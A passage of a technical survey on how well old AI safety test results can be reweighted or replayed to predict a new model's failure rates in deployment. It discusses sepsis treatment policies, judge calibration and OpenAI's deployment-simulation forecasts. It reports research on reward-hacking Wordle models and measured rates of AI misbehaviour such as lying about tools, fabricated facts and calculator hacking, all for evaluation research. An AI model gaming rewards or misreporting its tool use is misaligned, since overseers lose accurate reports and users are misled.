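All these comparisons need records from the deployment, which hasn't happened yet, so evaluators have to use a stand-in, such as the traffic of an earlier product, a small pilot or prompts they wrote themselves. If the stand-in for the new assistant came from an older chat product, it would contain no payment requests, and the classifier, the plot, the balance check and the mean weight could all look fine. The evaluators would learn about the gap only by reading the product plan and listing what the new tools can do.

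### Distance from the tested cases

Other checks measure how far a new case lies from the tested ones. In *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, King and Zeng (2006) proved that the farther a what-if question lies from the data, the more its answer depends on the choice of statistical model. They also give a test based on the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the existing records. If conversation length is the only feature, the hull is the range from the shortest conversation to the longest. A new case requires interpolation if it falls inside the hull and extrapolation if it falls outside.

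The hull test needs no threshold and does not depend on how common a situation is. If "payment tool connected" is a feature, every test prompt has the value 0, so even one payment request lies outside the hull. In that respect, the hull test suits rare dangers better than a check on proportions does.

A convex hull can contain large empty regions. If all the test users were under 12 or over 60, a 35-year-old would lie inside the hull but far from any data. Researchers therefore often add a measure of how much data lies nearby, such as the Gower distance, which averages the differences across features after scaling each by its range. With many features, almost everything can also fall outside the hull. When all the features are yes-or-no, a combination that never occurred in the test is always outside, because no average of other combinations can equal it. Twenty such features have more than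 a million combinations, and 10,000 test prompts can include at most 1% of them.

A prediction outside the hull can still be right, because someone who knew the true relation between the features and the failures could extrapolate safely. *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, a response to criticism of the 2006 paper, defends data-based measures by arguing that researchers are usually unsure of that relation.

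Some gaps are a matter of degree, for example when a company wants to let an agent work for 200 steps without supervision and most of its tests were shorter. *Feasible Dose–Response Curves for Continuous Treatments Under Positivity Violations* (Bao and Schomaker, 2025) proposes a check for such settings, the non-overlap ratio, and applies it to the HIV drug efavirenz in children in Zambia and Uganda. Children break down the drug at very different speeds, so a blood concentration that is common in one child may be practically unattainable in another.

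For each combination of traits, Bao and Schomaker find the most typical concentrations, those that together make up, say, 95% of the probability. The non-overlap ratio of a concentration is the share of children for whom it falls outside this region. The ratio runs from 0 (supported for everyone) to 1 (supported for no one), with no established cut-off. In their data, support was good from about 1 to 3.5 mg per litre and weak near zero and above 3.5. A fixed limit on the probability density would be simpler, but its meaning would change with the units. For example, measuring an agent's working time in minutes instead of hours divides every density by 60.

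For the agent, the ratio would be the share of deployment tasks for which 200 steps is outside the typical range in the test. The ratio doesn't show how much data there is. Evaluators can fit a typical range to a task type with only three test runs and be too confident in it.

### Locating the gap

Evaluators can see from a score near 1 that a record is unusual for the test, but not why. In *Positivity Validation Detection and Explainability via Zero Fraction Multi-Hypothesis Testing*, Wolf, Shabat and Shteingart (2021) describe unsupported records with rules that people can read. They sort the classifier's scores into 100 bins and look for bins that contain records from only one group. They then test whether each gap is larger than chance would explain, correcting for the number of tests. Next, they train a decision tree to separate the records in the significant bins from the rest. The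 tree's branches are the rules, such as "profile age above 1,500 days". To keep the rules short, they stop splitting a branch once 90% of its records lack support, or when it contains less than 1% of all the unsupported records.

Wolf and colleagues tested the method on data from a software company's email campaign. They deleted one segment of customers from the group that received emails, and the method recovered the rules that defined the segment. Deleting a known set of records is a useful way to test any of these checks, because a classifier can have good average accuracy and still fail on the few records that matter.

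The significance test limits what the method can find. With equal numbers of test and deployment records, a bin with no test records needs about seven deployment records to be significant at the 1% level, and more after the correction. Seven records are 0.07% of a sample of 10,000. A request that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would probably not appear in that sample.

Sun, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *When is Off-Policy Evaluation (Reward Modeling) Useful in Contextual Bandits?*, try to forecast where an estimate will be wrong. Their method, DataCOPE, trains several models to predict the outcome of a response in a given situation. The total variance of the predictions has two parts:

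total variance = variance of the models' average predictions + average variance within each model.

The first part is large where the models disagree, which suggests data are scarce there. The second is large where outcomes are noisy, and more data of the same kind will not reduce it. A regression then uses both parts to predict the error for each case, so evaluators can see which groups of cases are hard to evaluate. Sun and colleagues apply the method to clinical guidelines and to reward models, which score a language model's responses during training.

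DataCOPE is least reliable where support is missing. It fits its regression to known outcomes from held-out records of the same data set, so in a region with no records, its forecast of the error is itself an extrapolation. Models with a similar design can also make the same prediction about something absent from all their training data. For example, several models trained on harmless chat might all predict that payments never fail.

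### The choice of features

Every check so far depends on which features the evaluators record. Suppose they give the classifier only the text of each prompt. "Send 50 dollars to Anna" resembles "How do I send 50 dollars to Anna?", which the chat test may well include. The classifier could give both prompts a moderate score, although the assistant makes a transfer in response to the first and explains one in response to the second. The two cases differ in the tools the assistant has, which analyzing the prompt's wording can't reliably reveal.

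Too much detail causes the opposite error, where a check finds missing support because of a difference that may not affect safety. If every test prompt has a date in March and every deployment prompt has one in June, a classifier that uses the date will separate the two sets perfectly and indicate no overlap. The classifier cannot show whether the date is safe to ignore, because it learns what distinguishes the two sets, not what makes the assistant fail.

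With text, evaluators often compare passages by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns so that similar passages get similar numbers. The result then depends on which passages the model gives similar numbers. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, compared several measures on the same prompts. Their framework, LENS, compares prompts from different periods, user groups and regions in WildChat, a collection of about a million real user queries to OpenAI's models.

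One of the measures, MAUVE, compares how two sets of prompts are spread across an embedding space, on a scale from 0 (no resemblance) to 1 (identical). Random samples from the collection scored 0.96 against each other, while prompts from different user groups scored 0.61, a clear shift. But when measured by perplexity, which is how badly a model trained on one set predicts the text of the other, prompts from different user groups were slightly closer to each other than random samples were.

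### Does measured shift predict worse performance?

Seegmiller and Preum also tested whether shift is associated with worse answers. They trained 81 models, starting from three open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and evaluated them in 192 combinations of training and evaluation data. They used GPT-4o to judge whether each model answered better than one trained on prompts from the same period, group or region as the evaluation prompts.

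| Difference between training and evaluation prompts | MAUVE | Lost to the rival | Beat the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Region | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

Measured shift and losses rose together as the time between periods grew, but measured shift did not reliably track losses across different kinds of shift. User groups had the least measured shift of the three kinds but almost the highest loss rate. Tokyo and California, a pair of regions, had the same MAUVE score as the average pair of periods (0.54), but their loss rate was 77% rather than 44%.

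The study design probably explains part of this contrast. In the comparisons over time, the two models shared much of their training data, because the rival trained on all prompts up to the evaluation period, including the periods that supplied the other model's data. In the other comparisons, their data came from different groups or regions. Frequent users also sent many near-copies of the same template, so a rival trained on their prompts may have been tested on almost the same questions.

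The study measures answer quality and the shift from training to use, so it is only indirect evidence about safety tests. Still, it is a reason not to apply a threshold set for one kind of shift to another. A company that has tracked MAUVE scores and failures over several months could use a falling score as a warning of further change over time, but it could infer little from that score about a launch in a new country.

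### Treatment policies for sepsis

These checks failed or were falsely reassuring in a well-studied medical case, the treatment of sepsis. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, which doctors treat with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Several research groups have used reinforcement learning, which learns sequences of decisions from their eventual rewards, to work out better doses from hospital records. They then used off-policy evaluation to estimate how patients would have fared with those doses.

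*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) examines the method on the records of 19,275 intensive-care patients. Every four hours, the learned policy picks one of 25 combinations of doses. A patient's weight is the product of the weights for each decision, so it is zero if the doctor departed from the policy even once.

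Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had a weight above zero, and the ESS cannot be larger than that number. Their stays were also unusually short, averaging 3.7 four-hour intervals, compared with 13 in the whole group. Even a policy that always made the doctors' most common choice left only 167 patients with a weight above zero. So few patients remain because the probabilities of agreement multiply across steps. If doctor and policy agreed 70% of the time at each step, they would agree on all 13 steps for about 1% of patients. The same arithmetic applies to an AI agent that makes a long series of tool calls.

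With one standard estimator, never treating anyone appeared to be the best policy. Only patients who had received neither treatment had non-zero weights, and they were at lower risk to begin with. The learned policy had a related flaw. It tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm had no data showing that withholding treatment would be worse.

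The choice of features mattered here too. Gottesman and colleagues represented each patient's condition as one of 100 clusters and learned a treatment policy from these clusters. When they repeated the clustering from other random starting points, the new policies recommended the same treatment as the first only 26% of the time. With 200 clusters, agreement fell to 14%.

Spear and colleagues applied the covariate balance check to the sepsis problem, comparing patients who received different sequences of treatment over up to 18 steps. On test data, weighting made the groups more alike only in the first two steps. After that, the weighted groups differed more than the unweighted ones. The differences also exceeded the 0.25 limit, but this is weaker evidence because their version of the standardised difference has a smaller denominator, which makes its values larger. When they restricted the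 decisions to five levels of fluids, weighting improved balance in the first four steps.

Two common remedies for extreme weights, clipping and self-normalisation, hid the problem. Clipping sets a maximum weight. After enough steps every patient's weight reaches that maximum, so the weighted comparison is the same as the unweighted one. Self-normalisation divides each weight by the total for patients with the same sequence of treatments. With 25 options at each step, three steps allow 15,625 sequences, so before long a typical sequence has at most one patient, whose weight divided by itself is 1. Under both remedies, weighting therefore appeared harmless at later steps only because it no longer had any effect.

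Spear and colleagues conclude that the sepsis studies are at high risk of bias, that the balance check cannot cope with such long sequences, or both. Either way, nobody can yet conclude that the studies' results are statistically robust. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, infer from the small effective samples that hospital records are better suited to refining what doctors already do than to discovering new treatments. This is because many more patients have received care that resembles a policy close to existing practice.

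## Can old test results be reweighted for a new use or a new model?

Evaluators can often reweight old results for a new mix of users and tasks, because a few categories can describe the change. Reweighting them for a new model is much harder, because the new model writes different responses to the same prompts, and small differences in the probability of each word multiply over the length of a response. If evaluators can run the new model, they usually learn more by grading its responses to the old prompts.

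### A new mix of users and tasks

Suppose the company in the running example also plans a product for clinics, where 90% of requests would be medical and 10% general chat. Reweighting its 10,000 test results as before gives an estimated failure rate of 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 0.105% ≈ 0.91%. Each medical prompt now has a weight of 18, which lowers the ESS to about 620.

This assumes that someone has graded every response correctly. If only doctors can do that, the company may be able to afford just 1,000 grades. An AI judge, which is a language model that grades responses, can cheaply cover all 10,000 but makes mistakes. Zhang and colleagues derive an estimator that uses both sets of grades:

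estimate = Y_L − β · (S_L − S_T).

Y_L is the failure rate the doctors find in the subset L they grade. S_L and S_T are the shares of that subset and of the whole pool T that the judge flags. All three are averages weighted to match the deployment. Suppose the doctors' rate is 1.0%, and the judge flags 2.0% of the subset but only 1.0% of the pool. The subset seems, by chance, to contain more failures than the pool, so with β = 0.5 the estimate falls to 1.0 − 0.5 × (2.0 − 1.0) = 0.5%.

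A judge that is too strict raises S_L and S_T alike, so its strictness doesn't distort the estimate on average. This holds only if the doctors' prompts are a random sample of the pool. The coefficient β, which evaluators calculate from the same data, affects the estimate's precision.

Zhang and colleagues show that the judge improves the precision of the estimated failure rate within one category by a factor of 1/(1 − (1 − π)R²). Here π is the share of prompts with expert grades, and R² is the share of the variation in those grades that the judge's scores explain. If experts grade 10% of the prompts and the judge's scores explain half the variation, the factor is about 1.8. On eight benchmarks, they measured factors between 2.7 and 11 for rates within categories. They give theory but no experiments for the deployment-weighted version.

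### When the raters differ from the users

The people who rate the responses can also differ between test and deployment. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) studies ratings of qualities such as safety and helpfulness, which depend partly on who is rating. Crowdworkers tend to be younger and better educated than the general population, for example, while the users of a healthcare chatbot may be mostly older women. Many crowdworkers also skip sensitive content.

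Guerdan and colleagues correct for both problems by dividing the importance weight for each kind of rater and content by the probability that such a rater completes the rating. If a group is twice as common among users as among raters, and its members skip half the responses they see, each rating they give counts 2/0.5 = 4 times.

Researchers have three main ways to use such data, which an invented example can illustrate. Everyone in it completes their ratings.

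| Age group | Share of raters | Share of users | Responses the group rates harmful | AI judge's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 80% | 50% | 10% | 8% |
| 40 and over | 20% | 50% | 20% | 14% |

The raters find 12% of responses harmful on average, but the users would find 15% harmful.

Inverse-probability weighting, the reweighting method from the earlier sections, gives each younger rater a weight of 0.625 and each older rater a weight of 2.5, which produces the correct 15%.

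The direct method predicts the outcome for each case in the deployment and averages the predictions. It needs no weights, but errors in the predictions carry over into the estimate. Here it gives (8 + 14)/2 = 11%.

A doubly robust estimator starts from the direct estimate and adds a weighted average of the predictor's errors on the cases with known outcomes:

estimate = average prediction in the deployment + weighted average of (outcome − prediction) in the test.

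The judge's predictions are 2 points too low for younger raters and 6 points too low for older ones. Reweighting these errors to the user mix gives a correction of 4 points, so the estimate is 11 + 4 = 15%.

The name refers to the fact that the estimate is right on average if either the weights or the predictions are right. If ŵ and ĝ are the estimated weights and predictions, and w and g are the true ones, the bias is the test average of

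(ŵ(x) − w(x)) · (g(x) − ĝ(x)),

which is zero if either factor is zero everywhere. If both are wrong, some bias generally remains. In the example, giving everyone a weight of 1 would lead to an estimate of 13.8%.

Guerdan and colleagues improve the predictor by asking a language model to rate responses as a person of a certain age or background would. They do not treat these "persona" ratings as substitutes for human ones. In simulations, two of which used real rating data, their confidence intervals remained valid under stronger sampling bias than earlier methods' intervals did. Their approach still assumes that people with the same recorded traits would rate the same content the same way in testing and deployment.

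Double robustness doesn't fill gaps in support. Without test results for payment requests, we can't measure and correct the predictor's errors on them, so the estimate for those requests depends on the predictor alone.

### The weight of a whole response

When the model changes, evaluators can in principle keep the logged responses and weight each one by how much more likely the candidate model is to write it. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and choose each one in light of the prompt and the tokens so far. The weight of a response with T tokens is therefore a product:

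w = [q(a₁ | x) / p(a₁ | x)] · [q(a₂ | x, a₁) / p(a₂ | x, a₁)] · … · [q(a_T | x, a₁ … a_(T−1)) / p(a_T | x, a₁ … a_(T−1))],

where p is the logging model and q is the candidate.

Suppose that at every step the logging model chooses between two tokens with equal probability, while the candidate chooses them with probabilities of 55% and 45%. The mean squared weight for one token is 0.55²/0.5 + 0.45²/0.5 = 1.01, which alone would reduce the effective sample size by only about 1%. But the mean squared weight for the whole response is 1.01 raised to the power of its length in tokens.

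| Tokens in each response | Mean squared weight | ESS of 10,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.6 | 6,100 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 3,700 |
| 200 | 7.3 | 1,400 |
| 500 | 145 | 69 |
| 1,000 | 21,000 | about 1 |

At 500 tokens, a few paragraphs of text, less than 1% of the sample is effective.

The KL scale of Chatterjee and Diaconis gives a smaller sample size for this example. The divergence is 0.005 per token, or 2.5 over 500 tokens, which requires about 12 responses, or perhaps 110 after allowing for the spread of the weights. However, real models often differ by more. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, describe a divergence of 0.03 per token as tiny. In the two-token example, that would mean probabilities of about 62% and 38%. Over 500 tokens, this divergence adds up to 15, which requires exp(15), or about 3.3 million, responses.

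Positivity usually holds in theory, because a language model gives every token some probability. But if the logging model's settings exclude unlikely tokens, that model can never write some responses that the candidate can, which is a structural violation of positivity.

To calculate the weights, evaluators feed each logged response to both models and record the probability each model assigns to each successive token, a procedure called teacher forcing. Landesberg and Narayan found only one hosting service that did this reliably for open-weight models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not offer it for their chat models at the time.

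### Ranking five assistants

Landesberg and Narayan tested all three estimators on language models. They took 5,000 opening prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous models, and kept the 4,961 for which teacher forcing worked. Five assistants answered every prompt:

- the logging model, Llama 3.3 70B
- a "clone", which was the same model with a different random seed
- the same model with different standing instructions
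- a larger model, Llama 3.1 405B
- a deliberately unhelpful assistant, instructed to confuse and mislead the user

A small model, GPT-4.1 nano, served as the judge and scored every response from 0 to 100. GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much, also scored every response, and its scores served as the truth. Landesberg and Narayan gave the estimators between 5% and 100% of the GPT-5 scores and used these to calibrate the judge, fitting a curve that predicts the GPT-5 score from the judge's score. One version of the curve also uses the length of the response, because AI judges tend to give long answers higher scores.

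They ran 13 estimators on samples of different sizes, 16,250 runs in all, and checked how often each estimator ranked a pair of assistants correctly. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Method | Responses used | Pairs in the right order | Typical error in an assistant's average score (0–1 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting, raw weights | logged | 38% | 0.160 |
| Reweighting, stabilised weights | logged | 47% | 0.025 |
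| Direct, uncalibrated judge | fresh | 91% | 0.083 |
| Direct, calibrated judge | fresh | 94% | 0.026 |
| Doubly robust | both | 94% | 0.026 |

The unhelpful assistant was in four of the ten pairs, so always ranking it last would have put at least 40% of pairs in the right order. The raw weights put only 38% in the right order, so they cannot have ranked it last every time.

Most of the improvement came from fresh responses. The uncalibrated judge ranked 91% of pairs correctly when it scored what each assistant wrote. Calibration raised that figure by only a few points but made the scores much more accurate. The 95% confidence intervals never contained the true score without calibration, but they contained it about 95% of the time with calibration and a suitable method for calculating the intervals.

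The doubly robust estimator did no better than the direct method. Landesberg and Narayan had expected it to do better because it also used the logged data. They attribute this result to there being so little overlap that the weighted correction added noise and almost no information.

### A misleadingly high effective sample size

The raw weights had a very low effective sample size (ESS), as expected. Landesberg and Narayan stabilised them by replacing each weight with a smooth function of the judge's score for that response. This raised the ESS above 80% for every assistant, but the rankings were still only about as accurate as chance.

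| Candidate | ESS, raw weights | ESS, stabilised weights | Target-typicality coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 26% | 99% | 80% |
| Different instructions | 0.6% | 95% | 49% |
| Larger model | 0.7% | 82% | 19% |
| Unhelpful assistant | 0.4% | 85% | 26% |

Smoothing makes the weights nearly equal, which raises the ESS whether or not the logged responses resemble the candidate's. It also keeps every estimate close to the logging model's own average, which probably explains why the stabilised method had such a small error in the previous table. The error figures leave out the unhelpful assistant, and the other assistants were about equally good, so giving them all similar scores was nearly right but useless for ranking them. Clipping had a similar effect on the sepsis data.

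The last column measures coverage more directly. Landesberg and Narayan define a response as typical of the candidate if its average surprisal per token, computed with the candidate, is no higher than the 90th percentile for the candidate's own responses. Target-typicality coverage is the share of logged responses that are typical, and it was between 19% and 49% for every assistant except the clone.

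They also derive a lower bound on the standard error of a reweighted estimate. Let α be the share of the candidate's responses that fall in the typical region (here 0.9), β the share of logged responses that do, n the number of logged responses, and σ the smallest standard deviation of the outcome for any response in the region. Then

standard error ≥ (α/√β) · √(1 + χ²) · σ/√n,

where χ² measures how differently the two models spread their responses within the region. The first factor arises because weights in the region average α/β. Their mean square is at least (α/β)², and a share β of the sample has such weights, so the region contributes at least α²/β to the mean squared weight.

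Landesberg and Narayan recommend using logged data only when coverage is at least 0.70, a threshold they set for detecting differences of 0.02 with about 5,000 prompts. Only the clone, the one candidate that doesn't need evaluating, met this threshold.

But low coverage explains only part of the failure. For the larger model, the first factor is 0.9/√0.19 ≈ 2.1, so low coverage alone would roughly double the error. The reported total inflation is about 24 times, so most of it must come from mismatch within the region. The assistant with different instructions had much better coverage, at 49%, but its error was inflated even more, by about 60 times. A coverage score above 0.70 would therefore not be enough to make reweighting safe.

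The weights were also unreliable. The clone was identical to the logging model, so its ESS should have been 100%, not 26%. Landesberg and Narayan blame inconsistencies in how the hosting service calculated probabilities, but they could not fully separate this problem from the lack of overlap.

Landesberg and Narayan therefore also ran a simulation with exact weights. When the two models differed by a medium or large amount, coverage fell from above 0.8 at 25 tokens to below 0.01 at 400, and reweighting's error grew by a factor of 20 to 50. The direct method's error stayed the same at every length. Reweighting worked better when the models were very similar, and they suggest it may also work for short outputs, such as a choice between a few tools.

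### Does the judge's calibration carry over?

Fresh responses remove the need for overlap between the two models' texts. But the calibration curve still comes from the logging model's responses, and the judge may make different mistakes on the candidate's. Landesberg and Narayan test for this by obtaining reference grades for a small sample of the candidate's responses (they suggest 50 to 200). If the calibration carries over, the average difference between the reference grade and the calibrated score should be about zero.

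The clone, the larger model and the assistant with different instructions all passed. The unhelpful assistant failed because its calibrated scores were 0.31 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. When a candidate fails, Landesberg and Narayan recommend recalibrating on its own responses or not reporting a score.

Part of this is another support problem. In a second experiment, assistants wrote short programs, and automatic tests checked whether the programs worked. The judge gave 31% of the responses from a deliberately bad programmer scores below the bottom tenth of those used for calibration, where the calibration curve had little data. The calibrated scores of GPT-4o mini, which was also the judge, were too high as well, by 0.065. Landesberg and Narayan warn against letting a model judge its own work without such a check.

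An average difference of zero does not rule out errors that cancel. For example, the judge may rate medical answers too favourably and chat answers too harshly. The test is also weak when failures are rare, because at a failure rate of 0.55%, a sample of 200 responses would contain about one failure, too few to show whether the judge detects the candidate's failures.

Using GPT-5 as the reference also limits the main result. The 94% measures how well a cheap model reproduces an expensive model's rankings, and people might have ranked the assistants differently. Both models came from OpenAI and used the same grading instructions, so they may share preferences that make calibration look easier than it would be with human grades. GPT-5 also graded each response only once, at a setting where scores vary between runs. The grading criteria were relevance, helpfulness, clarity and completeness,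 so a clear and complete answer to a dangerous question could score well. The programming experiment avoids these problems because it grades programs by whether they pass their tests. In that experiment, calibration reduced the error by 18% with 49 reference grades and by 60% with 244.

The direct method closes the gap in responses but not the gap in prompts. The 4,961 prompts came from visitors to one website, and replaying a product's own past conversations would match its deployment more closely.

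### Matching responses by meaning

Sequence weights treat two responses as different even if they give the same advice in different words. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) looks for overlap in meaning instead. It turns each prompt and response into an embedding and compares responses by the distance between their embeddings. The method needs no token probabilities, so it also works for models that evaluators can reach only through a company's interface.

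Humans have graded the logging model's responses but not the candidate's. Optimal transport, a method for matching two sets of points at the lowest total distance, sets the weight of each graded response. In its simplest form, it matches every candidate response to the nearest graded one. If a graded response is the nearest match for 3% of the candidate's responses, it gets a weight of 3%. Xiang and colleagues use a smoothed version and put the weights into the doubly robust formula. They average an AI judge's scores for the candidate's responses, then add the weighted average of the judge's errors (human grade minus judge's score) on the graded responses.

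They tested the method on human preferences from Chatbot Arena. To estimate how often people preferred GPT-4 to a group of other models, they used 1,600 graded responses from a much weaker model, Koala-13B. The true figure was 75.5%. The method's estimates were off by 4.9 percentage points on average, compared with 8.6 points when every graded response counted equally and 8.8 points for a doubly robust estimator with weights from a classifier. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the method was off by 1.0 point, equal weighting by 7.5 points and the doubly robust estimator by 6.5 points.

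The method assumes positivity in the embedding space instead of among exact texts. It also assumes that the judge's error depends only on the embedding and changes gradually across the space. Safety failures can easily violate the second assumption. "Take 5 mg" and "take 50 mg" probably have similar embeddings, but one may be correct and the other fatal. If the judge misses the difference and the graded set contains only the correct dose, the matching can't reveal the mistake.

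Missing support is also easy to overlook here, because every response has a nearest neighbour, however distant. The method would match the assistant's first payment to some chat response and produce an estimate as usual. Xiang and colleagues therefore compare each candidate response's distance to the nearest graded response with its distance to the nearest other candidate response. A ratio near 1 suggests good support. The ratio was 0.98 on Chatbot Arena and almost 6 on a second data set, RewardBench 2, where the errors were larger. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the average error was 10.3 points, compared with 13.9 when every graded response counted equally.

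That ratio may exaggerate the difference between the data sets. The candidate's responses were only slightly farther from the graded ones on RewardBench 2 than on Chatbot Arena (0.96 versus 0.86). The ratio was high mainly because they were very close to one another on RewardBench 2 (0.16, versus 0.87 on Chatbot Arena), possibly because the same response appeared in several comparisons.

In a simulation with a large shift, the method removed only about half of the error caused by ignoring the shift, even though Xiang and colleagues had built the embedding from exactly the features that mattered. Their theoretical guarantee is also weak for text. Part of the error bound shrinks as n^(−1/d), where n is the number of graded responses and d is the effective dimension of the embeddings, which they estimate at 24 to 29. With d = 24, halving that part of the bound would take about 17 million (2²⁴)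 times as many graded responses. The actual error may fall much faster than the bound.

### Choosing the best of several responses

In one common case, evaluators know exactly how the candidate differs from the logging model. Best-of-N sampling generates N responses from the same model and shows the user the one with the highest score from a separate scoring model. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, show that the importance weight then depends only on the rank of a response's score. If a response scores higher than a share F of the model's responses to the same prompt, and there are no ties, its weight is

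w = N · F^(N−1).

Evaluators can estimate F by sampling more responses, without access to token probabilities.

Because F is spread evenly between 0 and 1 among logged responses, the mean squared weight is N²/(2N − 1). The effective share of the sample is the reciprocal, (2N − 1)/N², or about 2/N for large N.

| N | Effective share of the sample |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 4 | 44% |
| 16 | 12% |
| 64 | 3% |
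| 512 | 0.4% |

The loss depends on N, not on response length, so old results remain useful for small N even when responses are long. The weight also never exceeds N, so by the ceiling argument for limited weights, best-of-16 can fail at most 16 times as often as the plain model on the same prompts.

Evaluators still need real outcomes, because the scoring model predicts them imperfectly. On 1,319 school mathematics problems, Schweisthal and colleagues found that as N, the number of responses to choose from, increased, the chosen response's score kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. One of their rules for choosing N therefore picks the value with the highest lower confidence limit on the improvement over a single response. If no value has a limit above zero, the rule keeps N = 1.

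### Different or harmful?

If the ESS collapses, the candidate behaves differently from the logging model. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, examines whether the collapse also shows that the difference is harmful. The author trained a small language model to play Wordle, a game of guessing a hidden word from hints about its letters. The game allowed only 156 words, so the author could calculate the importance weights exactly.

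Some of the models were "reward hackers". They scored higher under a flawed rule that rewarded hints, but lower on the true measure, which rewarded solving the game quickly. Seven attempts to produce such a model through reinforcement learning failed, so the author trained the hackers to imitate a scripted player that exploited the rule. The strongest one looked better by the share of games solved, which rose from 53% to 64.5%, but it took so many turns that its true score fell from 0.245 to 0.207.

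Every confirmed hacker evaluated had an effective sample size (ESS) of 0.00 as a share of the sample. But the best of the honestly improved models had an ESS of only 0.03, also too low for a reliable estimate. The author then tried six diagnostics based on the logs, comparing the hackers with a harmless model whose importance weights varied as much. None met the standard the author had set in advance for being specific to hacking. Reweighting worked well for a harmless model that had changed only slightly, giving an estimate of 0.397 when actual play gave 0.385 to 0.401.

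One other measure did separate the groups. The logging model gave every word at least a small minimum probability, and the measure was how often each candidate chose a word at that minimum. The share was at most 5% for the harmless models, 12% for a model that was simply bad, and 15–16% for the hackers. The paper does not call this a hacking detector. A hacker could stick to words that the logging model often chooses, and a harmless model could prefer unusual ones, but the study included neither case. It also used a single training seed and one very small model. The paper suggests using the measure only to decide which candidates to run and evaluate directly first.

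## How well does replaying real conversations predict a new model's behaviour?

In replay, the candidate model writes new responses to prompts from real users. Williams and colleagues tested this method, which they call "deployment simulation", on ChatGPT. OpenAI later released the models, so the researchers could compare each forecast with the rate of misbehaviour in real use. Most forecasts for the newest model, GPT-5.4, were within a factor of two of the real rate. But the previous model's rates were about as accurate a guide, and the largest forecast error was a factor of 21.

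The method has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the old model, Y. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the candidate model, X, write the next response in an environment that resembles the real product.
3. Search the new responses automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Fix the grading instructions for every kind of misbehaviour, then count how often each one occurs. The share for type c, written r_c(X → Y), is the forecast of r_c(X), the rate in real use.
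5. After release, apply the same graders to X's real conversations and compare.

### What replay leaves uncorrected

If x is the opening of a conversation and a is the candidate's response, replay produces exchanges with probability p(x) · q(a | x) · p(e | x, a), while the deployment would produce them with probability q(x) · q(a | x) · q(e | x, a). The middle factor is the same because the candidate writes the response in both cases, so evaluators don't need the token-by-token weights that collapse on long texts.

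Replayed inputs still differ from those the new model would see in deployment. Users' requests change from month to month, and the replayed part of a long conversation includes the old model's earlier answers, which the new model might have written differently. Replay also stops after one response, though simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve Williams and colleagues' estimates in preliminary experiments.

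The environment can differ too, including the web browser, other tools and the software that runs the model. But replayed conversations look real to the model. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of them as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones.

### Forecasts and outcomes

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with four successive models (the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4). About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues forecast the rates of 20 types of misbehaviour for each of the three later models. Eleven types were disallowed or harmful content, such as hate or encouraging emotional reliance, and most of the other nine were forms of deception or cutting corners, such as lying about tools. GPT-5 Thinking did the grading. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective, so the researchers made only the GPT-5.4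 forecasts without knowing the outcomes.

Across all 60 forecasts, the correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, such as predicting 15 or 6.7 cases per 100,000 when the true figure is 10. The largest errors were roughly ten times bigger.

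These figures are less impressive than they look, because the types differ so much in how common they are. Concealing uncertainty is always far more common than praising extremists, and any forecast that reflects this will correlate strongly with the outcome. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for simply reusing GPT-5.2's rates. The median error is also about 1.5-fold for both. The two methods differ mainly in where they go wrong, as a few of the 20 types show (rates per 100,000 responses):

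| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, which nobody could have learned from the old rate. But it also predicted that fabricated facts would fall to less than half their old rate, whereas they became more common. Nine of the 20 forecasts missed by more than a factor of 1.5, and all nine were too low, which is a worrying direction for errors in a safety forecast.

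Replay was better than OpenAI's stress test, Challenging Prompts, at predicting whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common. The stress test covers nine of the misbehaviour types, which gives 27 changes between successive models. Replay predicted the direction of 20 changes correctly and the stress test 16. Replay's whole advantage came from the 13 large changes discussed earlier, those of at least 1.5-fold, where it got 12 right and the stress test got 7. On the 14 smaller changes, replay got 8 right and the stress test 9.

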